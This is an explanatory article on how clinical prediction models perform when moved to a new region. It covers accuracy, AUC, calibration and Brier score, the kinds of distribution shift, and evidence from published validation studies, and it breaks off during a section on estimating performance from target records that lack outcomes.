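# Predicting how a clinical prediction model will perform in a new region

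## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes a patient's characteristics, such as age, sex, symptoms and blood pressure, and returns a probability. A diagnostic model estimates the chance that the patient has a disease now, and a prognostic model estimates the chance of a later event, such as death within 30 days. Doctors can use this probability to decide who needs a test, a drug or a bed in intensive care. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 600 prognostic models for COVID-19 alone, and note that very few models of any kind reach routine use.

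Many of these models are logistic regressions. A logistic regression multiplies each patient characteristic by a fixed weight, adds the products to a constant called the intercept, and converts the total *s* into a risk between 0 and 1 with the formula e^s / (1 + e^s). Machine-learning models replace the weighted sum with something more complicated but also output a risk between 0 and 1. Developers fit both kinds of model to patients whose outcomes they know, called the source population. The target population is the patients in the region where somebody wants to use the model. The question is how well the model will perform on the target population, and whether anyone can work that out beforehand.

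Developers normally test a model first in the setting where it was developed. The easiest way is to score it on the same patients used to train it, but this tends to overstate its performance the most. Collins and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from a trial of 20,207 injured patients and fitted a model of the risk of death to each sample. In the small samples, the model's measured ability to rank patients ranged from 0.7 to nearly 1, compared with 0.815 in the full data. Internal validation corrects for this, for example by refitting the model many times on resampled patients and subtracting the average overestimate. Done properly, it gives a realistic estimate of performance for patients like those in the source data.

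In external validation, researchers run the finished model, with its weights unchanged, on patients from outside the data used to build it, and compare its predictions with the patients' actual outcomes.

### Four measures, worked on ten patients

In a hypothetical group of ten patients, the model assigns a 20% risk of disease to five and a 60% risk to the other five. One of the five at 20% turns out to have the disease, as do three of the five at 60%.

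Accuracy is the share of patients the model classifies correctly at a chosen risk cutoff. With a cutoff of 50%, the model labels the five high-risk patients ill and the five low-risk patients healthy. It is right about three of the high-risk patients and four of the low-risk patients, so its accuracy is 70%. Accuracy is easy to explain but also easy to misread, because a rule that labels everybody healthy is 95% accurate where only 5% of patients have the disease.

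Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients, and the usual measure is the AUC, also called the c statistic. Pairing each of the four ill patients with each of the six well ones gives 24 pairs. The ill patient has the higher risk in 12 pairs and the lower risk in 2. The two risks are equal in the other 10, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every ill patient ranks above every well one.

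Calibration is whether the predicted risks match the observed rates. Here they match exactly, since one in five is 20% and three in five is 60%. With five patients in a group this would be luck. Real studies draw a curve across the whole range of predictions. Researchers often summarize calibration with two numbers. The observed/expected ratio is the number of outcomes divided by the sum of the predicted risks, here 4 / 4 = 1. The calibration slope describes the spread of the predicted risks. Its ideal value is also 1, and a value below 1 means the high risks are too high and the low ones too low.

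The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is written as 1 for ill patients and 0 for well patients. Lower scores are better. An ill patient with a predicted risk of 60% contributes 0.4² = 0.16, and a well patient with a predicted risk of 20% contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The squared differences for all ten patients add up to 2.0, so the score is 0.20.

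A flawed model can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, it might predict exactly half of each risk, giving 10% and 30%, or it might give all ten patients the average risk of 40%.

| Predictions for the ten patients | Accuracy (50% cutoff) | AUC | Observed/expected | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 20% and 60% | 70% | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Halved: 10% and 30% | 60% | 0.71 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
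| 40% for everybody | 60% | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.24 |

Halving the risks does not change how patients are ranked, so a study that reported only the AUC would not reveal the problem. But the Brier score is now worse than that of a rule that gives every patient the same risk.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a model that estimates the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack. The model was developed on 2,188 patients and tested on 38,642 others, of whom 7.0% died. The AUC of 0.81 and the observed/expected ratio of 1.01 were reassuring, but the calibration slope was only 0.72 because the model overstated risks above about 20%. Riley and colleagues think the model might still be useful, since its predictions were good between 5% and 10%, where they are more likely to affect a doctor's decision. The Brier score was 0.059, much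 lower than the 0.20 for the invented patients, but mostly because few patients died. Giving every patient the average risk of 7% would have scored about 0.065, so a Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how common the outcome is.

### Why a good result at home does not settle the matter

*Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports all these measures for a model that predicts which patients will need a long stay in intensive care after heart bypass surgery. On 2,076 patients from the database used to develop it, the AUC was 0.774, the Brier score 0.163 and the calibration slope 0.973. On 5,972 patients from another database, the figures were 0.645, 0.202 and 0.634. The model predicted roughly 5% too many long stays in both databases, so checking only the average predicted risk would not have revealed the decline in the other measures.

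That case is bad but not extraordinary. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed 572 studies of machine-learning models for intensive care and found that only 84 included a test at a hospital outside the training data. Among those, the AUC was on average 0.037 lower at the new hospital, but the change varied widely. In about half of the cases the AUC fell by more than 0.05, and in 5.5% it rose by more than 0.05. So there is no standard amount to subtract from the AUC at the original hospitals to predict the AUC at a new one.

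Some of the loss comes from differences between patient populations. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUC was 0.76 in the data used to develop them and 0.64 in new data. The new data came from clinical trials, where patients tend to be similar, and similar patients are hard to rank by risk. Adjusting for case mix (the make-up of a population by age, sex, illnesses and severity) raised the median to 0.68. On that estimate, case mix accounted for about a third of the fall, and someone who knew the case mix in advance could in principle have predicted that part. The other two thirds needed another explanation, such as overfitting or differences in measurement or care.

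One obvious similarity between regions is not enough to judge how a model will perform in a new one. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (Ning, Volovici and colleagues, 2023) describes the use in other regions of a German score that predicts whether a patient's circulation will return after a cardiac arrest. Circulation returned in 43.8% of patients in Germany but 8.2% in a group of Asian countries, so researchers there had to replace the score's intercept. In Europe, however, two studies with rates of 44% and 50% found poor calibration in some groups of patients, while a study with a rate of 28% found good calibration.

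### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians sort the differences between two populations by what stays the same. Write X for a patient's recorded characteristics and Y for the outcome.

Under covariate shift, the mix of characteristics, P(X), changes, but the risk for a given set of characteristics, P(Y|X), does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of chest X-rays. One hospital may see many more abnormal X-rays than another, but a given set of findings carries the same chance of pneumonia at both.

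In label shift, by contrast, the frequency of the outcome, P(Y), changes, but P(X|Y) is fixed, so ill patients look the same in both places, and so do well ones. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of an outbreak, in which a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Suppose 80% of people with flu have a cough, and 10% of people without flu do. If 5% of patients have flu, the probability that a coughing patient has it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), about 30%. If 20% have flu, the probability is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), about 67%.

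Under concept shift, patients with the same recorded characteristics have different risks in the two regions. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives revised treatment protocols as an example of a cause. A new definition of the outcome can also cause concept shift, as can unrecorded factors. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a study of cancer patients, lists genetic changes in the tumour among the unrecorded factors that may be more common in one group than in another.

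Strictly speaking, the flu example also fits this last definition, because the coughing patient's risk went from 30% to 67%. Label shift has its own name because it multiplies every patient's odds of disease by the same factor, here 4.75, whatever their symptoms. Anyone who learns the new frequency of disease can correct for it. Concept shift in general follows no such rule, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks it as the most severe kind of shift.

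This distinction determines what one needs to find out about the target. If only the case mix has changed, the risk for each type of patient is the same as in the source, and one needs to know only how many patients of each type the target contains. If only the frequency of the outcome has changed, one needs to know only that frequency. If the risks themselves have changed in some arbitrary way, the change can be learned only from outcomes in the target. Real regions can differ in all these ways at once.

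### Four levels of knowledge about the target region

**With no information about the target**, one has the source result and results from other places. Van Calster and colleagues report on a model of death from COVID-19 tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the range to expect in a new place was 0.63 to 0.87. For the observed/expected ratio, the range was 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict more than four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half. One can also search the source data for the kind of patient on whom the model does worst, and treat that result as a warning.

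**Published summary statistics** are totals, averages or percentages for a population, without individual records, such as 30% obese or 40% over 65. They quickly show whether the target differs from the source. A statistician can also weight the source patients so that their averages match the target's, then measure the model's performance on the weighted patients. But most published figures are marginals, meaning that each describes only one characteristic. With the percentages above, anywhere from 0 to 30% of patients could be both obese and over 65.

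**Patient records without outcomes.** Unlike marginals, patient records show which characteristics occur together, and one can run the model on every target patient to see the predicted risks. Under covariate shift this is enough, in principle, to estimate every measure above. But the records cannot show whether covariate shift holds. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* states that the task is impossible with outcomes only from the source and no assumption about what has changed.

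If the new region has records with outcomes for enough patients, one can measure the model's performance there directly. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group. Even then, the result describes performance in one place at one time.

The levels are not fully nested. A published table often includes the frequency of the outcome, and sometimes the average characteristics of patients with and without it, but a file of records without outcomes has neither. For label shift, a small table may therefore be more useful than a large file of such records.

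In practice, people mostly have some information about the new region but not its patient records. El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, attribute this lack of access to privacy rules and commercial interests, and point out that summary statistics are much easier to share and may already be published. Riley and colleagues warn that collecting new data for an external validation can be slow and expensive.

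Records without outcomes are common partly because the outcome may not have happened yet. Testing a model of cancer recurrence within five years requires five years of follow-up. In other cases, nobody checked for the outcome. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies intensive-care patients whose outcome is recorded only if a clinician ordered the relevant laboratory test, and the patients clinicians choose to test are unlikely to be typical of the rest. Full tests remain scarce. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, searched the abstracts of 4,354 papers on clinical prediction models from 2025 and found that 13.9% mentioned external validation.

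### When an estimate is useful

A model's source result already provides a guess at how the model will perform in a new region. An estimate is useful if it is closer to the real target result than the source result is, meaning that the estimation error |estimate − target| is smaller than |source − target|. El-Hay and Yanover judge their own method by this comparison. Each performance measure has to be checked separately, because a method may estimate the AUC well and the Brier score poorly.

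The test is easier to pass when performance changes more between regions. The bypass-surgery model's performance fell from 0.774 to 0.645, so any estimate between about 0.52 and 0.77 would pass, including some that would badly mislead a hospital. By contrast, Collins and colleagues report that when the developers of a British model of deterioration in COVID-19 patients left out one region at a time and tested on it, the AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. The source result would have been a nearly perfect estimate there, and a more sophisticated one could easily have done worse. Passing therefore shows that an estimate is better than reusing the source result, but whether it is precise enough to act on depends on the size of its error.

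The target result has some noise in it. Even with 5,972 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the bypass model's AUC ran from 0.631 to 0.660, and differences between two estimates that are smaller than that range mean little. The test is also possible only in hindsight, because it needs the outcomes that the estimate is supposed to do without. Researchers therefore hide the target outcomes, make the estimate, and then compare it with the actual result, as in the experiment that took a COVID-19 model from southern Brazil to the north.

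## How differences between regions change a model's performance

A model's formula stays the same when a hospital in another region adopts it, so any change in performance comes from differences in the patients or in how the new hospitals treat, measure and record them. These differences can lower the AUC while every predicted risk stays correct, or make every predicted risk too low without changing the AUC.

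### Case mix

Accuracy is an average over patients, so the accuracy in a whole population is the average of the accuracies in its subgroups, weighted by their size. Suppose a model classifies 85% of non-obese patients correctly but only 70% of obese ones. In a region where 20% of patients are obese, its accuracy is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.82. Where 35% are obese, it is 0.65 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.70, or about 0.80. In general:

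performance in the target = sum over subgroups of (subgroup's share of target patients × performance in the subgroup)

The formula also works for the Brier score, which is another average over patients. With two subgroups, the change in performance is the change in one subgroup's share times the gap in performance between the subgroups. In this example, a rise in obesity of 15 percentage points lowers accuracy by 0.15 × 0.15, or about two percentage points. A rise in obesity alone could never take the accuracy below 0.70, so if the new hospital measured 0.65, something else would have to be different.

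All this assumes that the model does equally well on each subgroup in both regions. That assumption can fail because obese patients differ in other ways. If obese patients are older in the target region than in the source region, and the model does worse on older patients, its accuracy among the target's obese patients will be below 0.70. Finer subgroups help, but ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 subgroups, many of which will contain few source patients or none.

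The AUC is not a weighted average of this kind, because it compares pairs of patients, and many pairs contain patients from different subgroups. In the previous section's example, five patients had a 20% risk and five had a 60% risk. The AUC is 0.5 within each group, since everyone in the group has the same predicted risk, but 0.71 across all ten patients.

In another region, 90 of every 100 patients might have a 20% risk and 10 a 60% risk, with the model still predicting these risks correctly. There would be 18 ill patients in the large group and 6 in the small one. The different mix of patients is enough to lower the AUC from 0.71 to 0.60, because most pairs of an ill and a healthy patient now have the same predicted risk. But it also raises accuracy at the 50% cutoff from 70% to 78% and improves the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.17.

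For a model whose predicted risks are right, an exact formula describes this effect. Pick two patients at random, with risks *p* and *q*. The chance that the first is ill and the second well is *p*(1 − *q*), and the chance of the reverse is *q*(1 − *p*). The difference between these is *p* − *q*, so the model's whole advantage over a coin toss comes from the gaps in risk between patients. Averaging over all pairs gives

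AUC = 0.5 + D / (4m(1 − m))

where D is the average gap in risk between two patients and m is the average risk. In the ten-patient group, two randomly chosen patients differ by 0.4 half the time, so D is 0.2. The average risk is 0.4, and the AUC is 0.5 + 0.2 / 0.96 = 0.71.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) includes a simulation of a general practice and a hospital with the same average risk, one in three, but more similar patients in the hospital. With those settings, the formula gives the model an AUC of about 0.65 in the general practice and 0.61 in the hospital, even though its predictions are equally correct in both. A hospital that saw only the two AUCs might well conclude that the model was failing.

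Van Calster and colleagues describe a real example of the opposite pattern, from a study of ovarian cancer diagnosis models at 17 centres in 7 countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of the patients' tumours were malignant, compared with 10% at the other centres. The models' AUCs were between 0.90 and 0.95 at the specialist centres and between 0.85 and 0.93 elsewhere.

Sorting new patients by how closely they resemble the development patients can help show whether unfamiliar patients are causing a model's poor performance. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) does this with a generative model, which learns the pattern of characteristics among the development patients and scores each new patient against it. At every hospital used as the test site, prediction error rose as patients became less similar, and it rose more steeply at three of them. A poor overall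 result can therefore come mainly from patients unlike those in the development data, in which case the model may still be usable for the rest.

### When the outcome is more common

Under label shift, every patient's odds of disease change by the same factor, and Bayes' rule shows why. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. Prevalence is the share of patients with the outcome. For a patient with characteristics x:

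odds of disease given x = [P(x | ill) / P(x | well)] × [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)]

Under label shift the term in the first pair of brackets is the same in both regions. Dividing the target's equation by the source's cancels it, which leaves:

target odds = source odds × (target prevalence odds / source prevalence odds)

If prevalence rises from 20% to 35%, the prevalence odds rise from 0.25 to 0.54, so the odds for each prediction are multiplied by 2.15. A predicted risk of 50% has odds of 1, so its new odds are 2.15, which is a risk of 68%. A predicted 10% becomes 19%, and a predicted 90% becomes 95%. In a logistic regression, this is the same as adding the natural logarithm of 2.15, about 0.77, to the intercept.

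A change in prevalence also changes what a yes-or-no result means. Suppose a model flags 80% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 80% of well patients unflagged (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients at 20% prevalence, it flags 160 ill patients and 160 well ones, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are ill, is 0.50. At 35% prevalence, it flags 280 ill patients and 130 well ones, so the value rises to 0.68. The share of unflagged patients who are ill also rises, from 6% to 12%.

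The correction has uses beyond regional differences. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that developers often train on a balanced sample because the disease is rare. If a model is trained on equal numbers of ill and well patients and then used where 5% are ill, the correction lowers a prediction of 50% to 5%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) applies the correction to each demographic group separately, which is right if a disease has become more common in, say, men but not women.

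The correction does not fix errors the model already had. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that these errors stay the same size on the log-odds scale. In the example above, if the model predicts 50% for patients whose true risk in the original region is 60%, the corrected prediction is 68%, but the true risk in the new region is 76%.

### When the correction counts the same cases twice

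The multiplier is right only if the extra cases come from label shift. Prevalence can also rise because the target region has more patients with a risk factor that the model already uses, in which case the model already predicts higher risks for those patients.

Suppose a model uses a single risk factor. Patients without it have a 10% risk of the outcome, and patients with it have a 60% risk. In the source region, 20% of patients have the factor, so the outcome prevalence is 20%. In the target region the outcome prevalence is 35%, which could have happened in two ways.

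| | Source | Target under label shift | Target with more high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the risk factor | 20% | 27.5% | 50% |
| Prevalence | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| True risk without the factor | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| True risk with the factor | 60% | 76% | 60% |
| Average predicted risk, uncorrected | 20% | 24% | 35% |
| Average predicted risk, corrected | not needed | 35% | 48% |
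| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

In the last column the original predictions are perfect, and correcting them would lead a hospital to expect 48 ill patients in every 100 when there will be 35. The two prevalences alone are not enough to tell which column applies. If one of these two explanations fully accounts for the difference in prevalence, either the proportion of target patients with the risk factor or the model's average predicted risk in the target would be enough.

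The bottom row illustrates a general result, which van Amsterdam proves. Sensitivity and specificity depend only on how the predictions are spread among ill patients and among well patients. Label shift changes neither distribution, so the AUC stays the same, but calibration goes wrong. Under covariate shift, the AUC generally changes, but a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated if every kind of patient in the target also occurs in the source (the overlap condition). A model with calibration errors can get worse. For example, a model that overstates risk only for obese patients will overstate it more on average in a region with more obese patients, by the same weighted sum as for accuracy.

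Van Amsterdam also proposes using the direction of cause and effect to guess which situation applies. A prognostic model mostly works from causes to effects, as when age and diabetes predict a heart attack ten years later. Regions differ in how many people are old or diabetic, which should produce covariate shift. A diagnostic model mostly works from symptoms back to the disease that caused them, and regions differ in how common the disease is, which should produce label shift. If this is right, the AUC of a prognostic model should change more between regions than that of a diagnostic model.

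In a registry of published tests of cardiovascular models, the relative change in AUC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). But only 16 of the 1,170 tests concerned diagnostic models. The registry also had no figures on calibration, so that half of the theory went untested.

There are also good reasons to expect exceptions. Diagnostic models often include age, which is a cause of disease, not a symptom. Reviews of diagnostic tests find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, perhaps because places with more disease also see more advanced disease. Sometimes a third factor causes both the predictor and the disease. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. Where smoking is more common, both the risk of lung cancer given yellow fingers and the frequency of yellow fingers among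 lung cancer patients change.

If a model's AUC and calibration both stay about the same at a new hospital, the most likely reason under this theory is that the hospital's patients are much like the original ones, so the result is less reassuring than it may seem. Van Amsterdam argues that a test in which one measure stays the same and the other changes is stronger evidence that the model will work elsewhere.

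### Patients with the same record and a different risk

Concept shift has several sources.

Regions can differ in a cause of the outcome that the model leaves out. Suppose a vaccine cuts the risk of severe illness from 20% to 5%, and the model has no information on vaccination. Among otherwise identical patients, the average risk is 15.5% where 30% are vaccinated and 11% where 60% are. The vaccine works equally well in both places and only the case mix differs, but because vaccination is missing from the data, the difference looks like concept shift. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) lists genetics, diet, exercise and exposure to medicines or pollutants among the causes that vary with place.

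Differences in the quality of care between regions can also change a model's performance. Van Calster and colleagues summarize how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, performed in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start of that period, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, but deaths had fallen to 2.8%. The patients' predicted risk rose while surgery and aftercare got safer. The AUC did not reflect this change, varying between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. This example shows a change over time, but two regions with different standards of surgery could differ in the same way.

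The care patients receive can even reverse the apparent effect of a characteristic. Lasko and colleagues discuss a 1997 model of death among hospital patients with pneumonia. In its data, patients with asthma were more likely than others to survive because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on these data would be dangerous in a place without that practice. *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability over time* (van Klaveren, Zanos and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar effect in Dutch hospitals in 2020. Above the age of 70, a COVID-19 patient's chance of entering intensive care fell with age because hospitals had a policy of not admitting older patients there. The researchers had to exclude everyone over 70 when they tested models of intensive-care admission on Dutch data.

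A successful model can also change the care patients receive. If doctors treat the patients it rates as high-risk more aggressively, they will prevent some of the predicted events, and the model will seem to overstate the risk.

Measurement also differs between regions. Laboratories use different test kits, hospitals use different scanners, and the recorded values of some characteristics depend on which clinician asks the patient. In a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because the clinicians disagreed about what counted. Definitions of outcomes vary too. A company's sepsis model did worse in an outside test at least in part because the testers defined sepsis more carefully than the developers had. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model fitted to rough measurements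 may also do worse when it receives precise ones.

Hospitals also differ in what they record and when. Doctors order a blood test because they suspect something, so the existence of a result carries information about the patient. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) concludes that a model may transfer to new patients but not to new measurement practices, and that external validation should check both.

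A model can depend heavily on a hospital's habits. One model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture patients with others of the same age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than chance. Most of the model's apparent skill came from patient characteristics and how the hospital had handled the X-ray.

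*Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments* describes a model that used injury records from 15 European countries. Its AUC was 0.800 on test patients from the same countries, but averaged 0.658 when the researchers held out whole countries. Although they had removed the country's name from the data, a second program they trained could identify the country 95.3% of the time, mostly from the codes that each country's staff chose for objects, activities and causes of injury. The model had been relying partly on national coding practices, which did not help it in a country it had never seen.

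A model can perform poorly at a new site because of mistakes in its development as well as differences between sites. Lasko and colleagues separate these avoidable mistakes from causes that are inherent in clinical data. One such mistake is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns from its training patients. Another is an information leak. For example, if developers take the ill patients mostly from one source and the well ones from another, and number them in sequence, the patient number predicts the disease. Lasko and colleagues suspect that the inherent causes account for many failures, but know of no experiment that measures the share.

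### How large the changes have been

The largest body of evidence is the registry that van Amsterdam used. Tufts Medical Center in Boston maintains it, and it contains 1,382 models for cardiovascular disease. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* reports a search for every published external validation of these models. The search found 2,030 validations, but 58% of the models had none. The researchers measured the change in the part of the AUC above 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.77 counts as a 10% loss. The median change was a loss of 11.1%. A quarter of the validations showed a loss of more than 32%, and another quarter showed a gain of more than 2.7%.

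Models lost more performance when the test patients were less clinically similar to the original ones. The researchers graded similarity using a separate checklist for each heart condition. The median loss was 3.7% for closely related groups, 9.0% for related groups and 17.2% for distantly related ones. The median loss was also smaller for models developed by sound methods (0.9%) than for the rest (12%). That fits with what Lasko and colleagues say about avoidable mistakes, although only 20 of the 556 models graded for quality were developed by sound methods.

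The same researchers then ran 158 tests of their own on patients from clinical trials. The losses were much larger, at 30% in related groups and 55% in distantly related ones. To see how much of this came from case mix, they calculated the AUC that each model would have had in the trial patients if all its predicted risks were right, which is the quantity in the formula above. Relative to that AUC, the median losses were only 11% and 33%. The narrower range of patients therefore explained most of the loss in the related groups but less than half of it in the distant ones.

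Calibration was poor everywhere. The average error in predicted risk was half the average risk, and it was no smaller in the closely matched groups. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, however, calibration across six groups of surgical patients got worse as the groups became less alike. The results may differ because that study compared outcomes as well as patient characteristics, and a checklist of clinical similarity could easily miss a difference in how often patients die.

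*Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2024) used the same registry to estimate how much a model's AUC varies from place to place. It covered 469 models with 1,603 external validations. After allowing for the noise in each test, the standard deviation between places was about 0.055. Even with a standard deviation of 0.05, the 95% range for the AUC in a new place extends at least 0.1 either side of the estimate, however many tests are done elsewhere. For example, CRUSADE, a model for patients with angina, had an AUC of 0.82 in its first external test, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.87. After eight more tests, the pooled AUC was 0.69, and the expected range in the next place was 0.5 to 0.89, or from useless to very good.

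The same seems to be true of machine-learning models. Among the intensive-care models reviewed by Rockenschaub and colleagues, changes in performance ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, and models that predicted death did no better than models that predicted other outcomes. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed models that warn of kidney damage one or two days ahead. Seven of the studies reported AUCs for both the original setting and a different place or time.

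| Patients | Original AUC | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care; China, US, Netherlands | 0.86 | 0.86, and 0.84 in newly enrolled patients |
| Intensive care; Taiwan | 0.911 | 0.760 to 0.865 at four sites |
| Adult inpatients; China, several hospitals | 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.81 at five sites |
| Adult inpatients; China, one hospital | 0.936 | 0.823 to 0.833 |
| Children; China | 0.851 | 0.869 |
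| Intensive care; US | 0.88 | 0.84 and 0.82 |
| Intensive care; China and US | 0.720 | 0.577 and 0.798 |

In the last row, the same model's AUC fell by 0.14 in an American database and rose by 0.08 in a Chinese hospital, so the result of one transfer can be a poor guide to the next. The two highest original AUCs also fell sharply, as one would expect if they were partly due to luck or overfitting. Only two of the 13 studies in the review assessed calibration properly.

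Losses of this size also occur in other areas of medicine. In *ARMD-Predict* (2026), models trained at Stanford to predict antibiotic resistance performed unevenly at three other hospitals, with the largest fall from 0.838 to 0.738. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes a model that predicts death from cirrhosis, developed at 115 centres, whose AUC was 0.768 in low- and lower-middle-income countries and 0.867 in upper-middle-income ones. Its AUC was 0.859 among American veterans, even though 96% of them were men.

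*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* compares the accuracy of medical AI with that of doctors. The AI was right 82.9% of the time in studies from the city or country where it was developed and 74.1% of the time elsewhere. The doctors were right 77.3% and 76.3% of the time, respectively. The two groups contain different studies, so this is not a before-and-after comparison, but the doctors' similar scores suggest that harder cases were not the main reason for the AI's lower accuracy elsewhere.

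### Two cases in which the ranking held better than the risks

Van Klaveren and colleagues took two models that predict death from COVID-19 and tested each in the hospitals where the other was developed. One was developed at 12 hospitals around New York City and the other at four Dutch hospitals, both with patients from the first wave of the pandemic, between March and August 2020. The test patients arrived between September and December. The table includes the calibration intercept, also called calibration-in-the-large, which is the amount to add to the log odds of the predictions to make them right on average. Zero is ideal, and a negative number means the predicted risks are too high. If the intercept is −0.50, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% has an actual risk of about 38%.

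| Model and test patients | AUC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch model in the Netherlands | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.98 |
| Dutch model in New York | 0.78 | −0.33 | 0.82 |
| New York model in New York | 0.77 | −0.50 | 1.33 |
| New York model in the Netherlands | 0.81 | −0.39 | 1.55 |

The New York model ranked Dutch patients by risk more accurately than it ranked new patients in New York, but it overestimated risk in both places. The likely reason is New York's exceptional first wave in spring 2020, when 21.0% of patients died, compared with 10.1% in the second wave and about 10% in both Dutch waves.

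The recorded patient characteristics explain roughly a third of the fall in New York's death rate. A version of the model fitted to the whole first wave, with no allowance for the date, predicted that about 17.3% of second-wave patients would die. Changes in age, vital signs and blood tests therefore account for a fall from 21.0% to about 17%. The remaining seven points must come from something else, such as better treatment, less crowded hospitals or different decisions about whom to admit, and adjusting only for case mix would have missed them.

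Missing data complicate the comparison. The first-wave New York hospitals had no result for C-reactive protein, an important blood test, in 41% of patients, compared with 7% in the Netherlands. The New York patients who were tested may have been sicker than those who were not.

The study also shows that an AUC estimated in advance can be wrong. For the models of intensive-care admission, van Klaveren and colleagues calculated the expected AUC in each test group from the spread of predicted risks. For the New York model in the Netherlands, the expected AUC was 0.69, but the actual AUC was 0.80 (confidence interval 0.74 to 0.87). The patient characteristics were more predictive there, which could not have been detected from the model's predictions alone.

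The second case concerns radiation pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lungs after radiotherapy. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) first tested an older model, QUANTEC, on 580 lung cancer patients in China. QUANTEC predicts risk using only the average radiation dose to the lungs. At these patients' average dose, its formula gives a risk of about 7%, but 31% of them developed pneumonitis. QUANTEC was developed when radiotherapy techniques were different, and about half of the Chinese patients had also received immunotherapy, which can itself harm the lungs.

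Chen and colleagues then built a new model on the 580 patients and tested it, unchanged, on 100 patients at another centre. The AUC was 0.708 at the original centre and 0.718 at the new one. The calibration slope was 1.13, close to the ideal of 1, but the calibration intercept was −1.04, so patients with a predicted risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 26%. The Brier score improved slightly, from 0.215 to 0.207, despite these overestimated risks. Predicting the average risk of 25% for all 100 patients would have given a better score of 0.188.

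Chen and colleagues attribute the overestimate to a lower baseline risk at the new centre. Pneumonitis occurred in 30.7% of the original patients and 25.0% of the new ones. Under label shift, the prevalence correction for this difference gives an intercept of about −0.28. The observed shift is more than three times as large, so the difference in prevalence explains at most a small part of it. The new centre had only 25 cases among 100 patients, so some of the gap could be chance.

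The study may also contain a recording error. In its table of patient characteristics, an average of 19.7% of the new patients' lung volume received at least 30 units of radiation, but only 16.8% received at least 20. At least one figure must be wrong, because any tissue that received 30 units also received 20. The 30-unit figure is one of the model's inputs, and if it is too high, so are the predicted risks.

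## Estimating performance from the target region's patient records without outcomes

Hospitals in a new region can often supply their patients' ages, diagnoses and test results long before anyone knows the patients' outcomes. The weighted sum in the previous section can use these records by combining the model's performance in each subgroup, measured in the source region, with the size of each subgroup in the target region. This is hard to do when patients differ in ten or twenty ways at once.

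Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, proved that two conditions are enough. One is covariate shift, so that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same outcomes, on average and in their spread, in both regions. The other is overlap. Write "loss" for the penalty on a single prediction, such as its squared error. Then:

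average loss in the target = average, over target patients, of the average loss among source patients with the same characteristics

The proof does not require the prediction model to be a good one, so the result covers badly fitted models too.

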